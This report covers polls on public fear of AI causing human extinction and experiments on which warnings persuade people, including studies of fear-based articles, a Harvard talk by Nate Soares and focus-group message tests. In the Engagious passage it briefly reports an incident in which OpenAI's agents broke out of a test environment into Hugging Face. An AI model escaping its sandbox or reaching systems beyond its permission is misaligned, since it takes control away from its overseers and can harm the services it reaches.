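Majorities in both parties saw some risk of destruction, but Democrats were much more likely to call the dangers very serious. A party divide therefore seems to be forming over how much the risk matters. CBS News, however, reports from its own September poll that views of AI do not closely follow party or age. It found that the people most pessimistic about AI were those who expected it to take jobs.

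Younger people have soured on AI fastest, although they use it a good deal. SmarterArticles cites Pew's finding that 55% of Americans under 30 were more concerned than excited by mid-2026, the first majority in that age group. Gallup (2026), in a survey with Bentley University, also found that attitudes had cooled most among young adults. In Opinium's British poll, about a third of people aged 18 to 34 said they had cut down on AI or stopped using it. These questions covered AI in general, including its effect on jobs, so they do not show that younger people worry more about extinction.

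Women tend to be warier than men. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports a King's College London survey in which 18% of women agreed that AI was positive for humanity and 44% disagreed, compared with 24% and 39% of the public as a whole. Students were much more hopeful, with 43% agreeing. But in the American poll by Reuters and Ipsos, fear of losing a job to AI varied little by sex, age or education. Clearer Thinking, which runs online psychology studies, found that demographic traits explained only 8% of the variation in people's concern about AI.

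Familiarity with AI has sometimes mattered more than any of these traits. In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally worried about nuclear weapons, so the users were not just more anxious people. In the late 2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall. Users may have become worried because they saw what AI could do, or because they followed news that non-users ignored.

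### Beyond the United States

Public First put Politico's questions to more than 2,000 people in each of six countries: Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. Depending on the country, 55% to 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to the Ukrainian site Irtafax. The margin of error in each country was 2.2 points, so much of that ten-point range reflects real differences between countries. On average, 12% thought destruction was almost certain, compared with 17% in the United States. Between 22% and 33% thought the risk was very low or nonexistent.

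Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité par l'IA* ("A majority of French people see a real risk of AI destroying humanity") reports on a six-country survey in which only Germans and Spaniards were clearly less likely than the French to see at least a moderate risk. About 53% of Canadians and Britons would accept their country falling behind in exchange for safer AI, compared with 43% of the French. Canada is the only country in the survey outside the United States and Europe, and its answers resemble theirs. All six countries are wealthy Western democracies, and opinion in India, Nigeria or Brazil could be very different.

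In France, 62% saw at least a moderate risk and only 6% saw no danger. Half of French men and 31% of French women refused to let France fall behind in the race with other countries, even if keeping up meant taking risks. When Public First asked about the warnings from AI company staff, 49% of the French thought the staff sincerely believed in the danger, while a quarter thought the warnings were marketing meant to make the companies' products look powerful. Among people aged 25 to 34, 34% suspected marketing.

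## Which messages about AI risk change minds?

Polls record what people believe about AI risk, but they can't show which warning, if any, persuaded them. Randomised experiments can, especially if they include a control group that saw no message. Few researchers have run them on AI risk, and the people who cite the results often have different outcomes in mind. Some want more people to believe the danger is real, while others want the public to give the issue higher priority or support a particular law, or want voters to act on it.

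### What a warning does to belief

The largest experiments were three online studies run between February and June 2024. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, randomly assigned 10,800 people, mostly Americans, to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about existential risk, one about harms AI already causes and one about its benefits. The control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups.

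People who read about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, about half as large relative to the length of the scale, and after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, that result could have been due to chance. These effects are small, but participants read only five headlines. Hoes and Gilardi also came to think that their "capability" question mixed up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be.

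*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a summary of an Oxford master's dissertation, describes an experiment that tested whole articles on 1,200 Americans. One article was frightening, one focused on hopeful efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope. All three explained that AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control, and a control group read none of them. The frightening article raised perceptions of existential risk the most. Of its readers, 9% gave the risk the highest rating on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2% of the control group.

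The frightening article also raised support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. Support for a federal AI regulator rose after all three articles, and was highest after the hopeful one, though the differences between the articles could be due to chance. Readers of the hopeful article were more likely to think that regulation would work, and they found the article more credible than the frightening one. The researcher warns that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Because it used only one article for each emotion, something other than the emotion could also explain the differences.

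Other tests suggest smaller changes. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes showing Americans arguments for AI risk in four rounds and calls the results "very confusing". According to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, an automated summary, the average estimate of the risk rose by 1.3% when people saw only the arguments. When they also saw counterarguments, more people lowered their estimates than raised them. The results also changed depending on whether people answered with a text box, a slider or buttons, so a shift this small is hard to distinguish from an effect of the answer format.

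Studies without a control group tend to make messages look more persuasive. In a pilot by Wilson, people spent about three minutes on educational material about catastrophic risks, and 79% said afterwards that they were more concerned. But people who have just read a warning may say out of politeness that it moved them. A 2023 study of the American and Dutch public by the Existential Risk Observatory, described in *Paper Summary*, asked the same questions before and after, which is better than asking people to judge their own change, but it also had no control group.

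None of these researchers describes following up with participants weeks later to see whether the effect lasted. Such follow-ups are possible, as in a test of pro-immigration messages described in PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, where participants gave their views immediately afterwards and again after five weeks.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke about the book at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares (2026) report the audience's views before and after the event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

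About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe if nobody outside the companies interfered. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 people raising their estimates, 6 lowering them and 54 not changing them. The change varied with how much people said they had already heard about the subject.

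| Heard about the subject before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The other person had heard nothing. The pattern makes sense because the arguments were new to the people in the first row, while the experts had probably made up their minds. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have found the counterarguments more convincing, but only two experts changed their answers.

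The newcomers in this audience were unusual. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their initial estimates were about as high as the rest of the audience's. By comparison, the median answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. A talk that moves people who already think the odds are about even may not move someone who finds the idea absurd.

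Without a control group, the study also cannot separate the effect of the arguments from that of social pressure. The survey was anonymous, but people answered the same question twice about an hour apart, the second time just after hearing a speaker argue for a high number. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave, the remaining answers would overstate how far the whole audience was persuaded. People also rated their earlier knowledge after the talk, when some may have realised how little they had known. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, so independent replication is more important.

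### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics have long argued that stories about extinction distract from the harms AI already does, such as biased decisions and job losses. Hoes and Gilardi designed their studies mainly to test this claim. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed people's ratings of present harms, compared with the control group. The third study repeated measurements from the first two.

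| What people rated | First measurement | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| How serious those harms would be (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| How likely they are within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The fall of 0.42 is the best evidence for the critics, but it just missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for multiple tests. The third study, which had more participants and had each rate every statement instead of one, found no such fall. The only result in the table that was clearly significant after the correction is the rise of 0.18, which suggests that a warning about extinction makes people slightly more worried about present harms. People in all groups rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

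*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that one worry about AI tends to add to others rather than replace them. Hoes was more cautious in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present problems.

The experiments tested what individuals worry about, but many critics are concerned with what institutions focus on. Newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so extinction risk could crowd out bias in both, even if every reader worried about the two problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts the finding about individuals but treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

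*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the institutional argument into steps. One common claim is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which distracts from present harms. For this to be true, the talk must have caused the investment, and the investment must have reduced work on present harms. The paper proposes a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and fear of existential risk followed. In the 27-country newspaper study, existential risk appeared in only about 7% of the articles on AI's harms, which doesn't suggest that it crowded out much coverage of present harms.

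### Start with extinction or with jobs?

Campaigners who accept that AI might kill everyone disagree about whether to say so. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is the main evidence against leading with extinction. Two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation. The study tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 American adults in October 2025. Respondents saw four messages at a time, 15 times, and each time picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

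Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while those about inequality and mental health did badly. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Making people choose prevents them from calling everything important, but it yields only a ranking, which would be the same whether all 18 messages moved people or none did. The study had no control group and did not measure beliefs before and after, and saying that a message would make you write to Congress is much easier than writing. One bad message can also lower a theme's ranking. Mental health did poorly largely because of a line about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt reality. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but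 rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that messages about extinction do poorly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their lives. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these mechanisms on AI. An apparent exception is *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that they credit with mobilising the public. They explain its effect by arguing that its viewers knew about Hiroshima, and that millions of them remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

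If experience is what changes minds, a real incident should make catastrophe easier to believe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) offers some evidence for this from focus groups that reacted to a script as they heard it. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to fear catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophe no longer sounded like fearmongering to them.

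Engagious therefore recommends starting with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then telling the story of the incident, then raising catastrophe and finally proposing specific rules. The firm reports no scores or group sizes and had no control group. It also changed several things between the rounds, including open references to science fiction, so the incident may not explain all of the difference between them.

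Soares argues in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* that people notice when a speaker's stated worry is not the real one, so a campaigner who talks about deepfakes while fearing extinction will seem confused or dishonest. He adds that rules against deepfakes or AI-assisted terrorism would not stop companies from building superintelligence, and that there may not be time to lead the public gradually from those issues to extinction.

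Soares's evidence comes mostly from powerful people. At one dinner, other guests who worried about AI brought up nuclear material or terrorism, and an elected official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* also describes the responses when Soares and Yudkowsky sought endorsements for their book. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly, one gave qualified praise and one had no time. Few of the celebrities they emailed replied, and most elected officials declined to comment.

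Soares admits that this evidence is filtered. The book reached people willing to read it, and an endorsement shows that a subject is respectable enough to praise in public but is weak evidence about voters. The public evidence on his side is thinner. In *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, a canvasser for Alex Bores, a candidate in a 2026 New York congressional primary, reports that about 90% of the voters who stopped held a full conversation about AI. The canvasser told them that people "could lose control over" it. A commenter objected that many voters probably took this to mean that companies and governments would control AI, not that machines would take over.

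The two sides can both be right about their own evidence, because they are measuring different things.

| Evidence | Outcome measured | What did best |
|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Which message people say would make them act | Jobs and children |
| Engagious | Reactions to a script, and support for rules | Present harms, then an incident, then catastrophe |
| Oxford dissertation | Belief in the risk, and support for a pause | The frightening article |
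| Kestin and Soares | Belief in the risk | Plain talk of extinction, with nothing to compare it with |
| MIRI's endorsements | Prominent people's willingness to give public praise | Plain talk of extinction, with nothing to compare it with |

None of these results is a count of actions. In experiments on other topics, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a message's effect on attitudes did not predict its effect on behaviour. People sent 2,000 emails after Siliconversations' video, but nobody made a version about jobs to compare it with.

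Party strategists are interested in another outcome, votes. Surveys by Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance, though its importance was rising fastest. The firm also tests messages about AI and jobs. In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), ITIF accuses it of using leading questions and a false claim about job losses to find what moves voters towards Democrats. A message chosen for its effect on votes might win seats but teach people little about AI.

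Much of the disagreement depends on which policy a campaigner wants. Engagious found that participants supported six measures, including safety tests, incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over present harms will produce rules like these, which could also reduce the larger dangers, but they concede that it might lead only to age limits for chatbots. Someone who wants testing and audits may therefore not need to mention extinction. Soares wants to stop the race to superintelligence altogether, which seems hard to justify by talking about jobs.

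The same difference shaped the argument over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file yearly safety reports. After the governor vetoed it in 2024, one of its drafters thought the bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares thought it had been too timid, because politicians had taken it for ordinary regulation of a young industry. The failure of one bill isn't enough evidence to tell who was right.

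### Who delivers the warning

Trippenbach and colleagues cite research going back to the 1940s which found that voters are influenced most by opinion leaders in their own communities. That suggests the effect of a message about AI could depend on who delivers it. None of the AI-risk tests above had different speakers deliver the same warning, so the evidence on messengers is indirect.

Company insiders know the technology but may have something to sell. In the French part of Politico's September poll, twice as many people thought the staff who gave warnings were sincere as thought they were marketing. Jacob Coxon gave up unvested shares to speak, a sacrifice that a chief executive preparing to sell shares to the public does not make. That may make a departing employee more believable than Altman or Amodei, especially to the conservatives in Engagious' groups, but nobody has compared the two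 kinds of speaker directly.

Science creators already have their audience's trust. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, safety groups have mostly approached science educators and people who already post about AI, including the hosts of Veritasium, a YouTube channel with more than 20 million subscribers. These creators may not deliver the message in its strongest form. Hank Green, for example, doubts that AI would kill us, which probably makes him a poor advocate for banning superintelligence but a more credible guide for viewers who share his doubts.

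Janet Oganah, who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, reaches people whom the science channels may miss. She was born in Kenya and has lived most of her adult life in London. Her followers include people in East Africa, Britain, the United States and the African diaspora, who she says might not otherwise hear from the AI safety community. They know AI mainly through work, and she says many are starting to feel its effects "in a completely different way". Her experience fits the case for starting with jobs, although it is one creator's description of her own audience. A video about extinction would also have to explain why the danger matters to someone whose immediate worry is getting enough work next month.

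Politicians who take up a subject can make it seem normal to their supporters and suspect to their opponents. As late as March, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI had not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. That spring, Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck all endorsed a declaration on AI that called for "Keeping Humans In Charge" and for holding AI companies accountable. Labour unions and a conservative think tank also signed. The Inquirer notes that these allies do not necessarily share the movement's worst fears. A union, for example, can sign because its members fear for their jobs. The range of signatories is evidence of agreement about rules, but the gap between Democrats and Republicans in September's polls suggests that agreement about the danger is harder to keep.

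Religious leaders reach people who follow neither politics nor technology. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to AI in May 2026. It asks people to put the common good first, especially access to good jobs. It does not discuss existential risk or artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can), an omission Zvi Mowshowitz complained about in *AI #170*. Parishes may therefore hear a good deal about AI and dignity at work but little about losing control of AI.

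### Fatalism, distrust and violence

A frightened audience might give up instead of acting. One example is Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who had heard of the danger and said he could do nothing about it. Even the canvasser who found voters willing to talk about AI warned that people "will just demotivate" if the conversation is about everyone dying soon. Most voters who think extinction is likely do not rank AI among their top issues. Widespread resignation could explain this, but ordinary worry about prices would explain it equally well.

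The Oxford dissertation is the most direct test, and its results point the other way. People who read the frightening article were more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information and talk about the risk in the next six months, though the effects were small and these were only intentions. Fearful readers were also more likely to support regulation. In the results for the hopeful article, people who thought regulation would work supported it more. This suggests that campaigners can counter fatalism by describing the danger in full and then naming a measure that might reduce it.

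Alarm can also make people suspicious of the person raising it. The frightening article was less credible to its readers than the hopeful one. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that warnings of extinction also advertise AI as powerful enough to cause it. This objection is strongest against company heads and weaker against people with nothing to sell. Soares replies that evasion breeds distrust too, because people sense that something is being held back. The evidence so far doesn't show whether alarm or evasion reduces trust more.

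David Sacks makes nearly the opposite complaint, blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative views of AI. But Engagious' participants also disbelieved many of an optimistic script's promises about health, food and the economy. That suggests their doubts did not come only from safety campaigners, though a script written by the industry's side might have been more convincing.

The most serious charge is that talk of extinction leads to violence. In 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, and industry figures including Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The post shows at most that the suspect knew the book, not that the book caused the attack. Lehane also works for the company whose head was the target.

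Experiments are too small to show whether a message would lead a few people to violence. If it made one reader in a million violent, a study of 10,800 readers would have about a 1% chance of including such a person, while a film with 10 million viewers would reach about ten. Soares asks governments to act, and the book's endorsers present it as a case for international agreements, but a reader who believes that everyone will die within a few years may not wait for a treaty. Campaigners who state the danger plainly therefore have reason to say just as plainly that violence is wrong and would not stop AI development, and to suggest lawful ways for frightened people to act.
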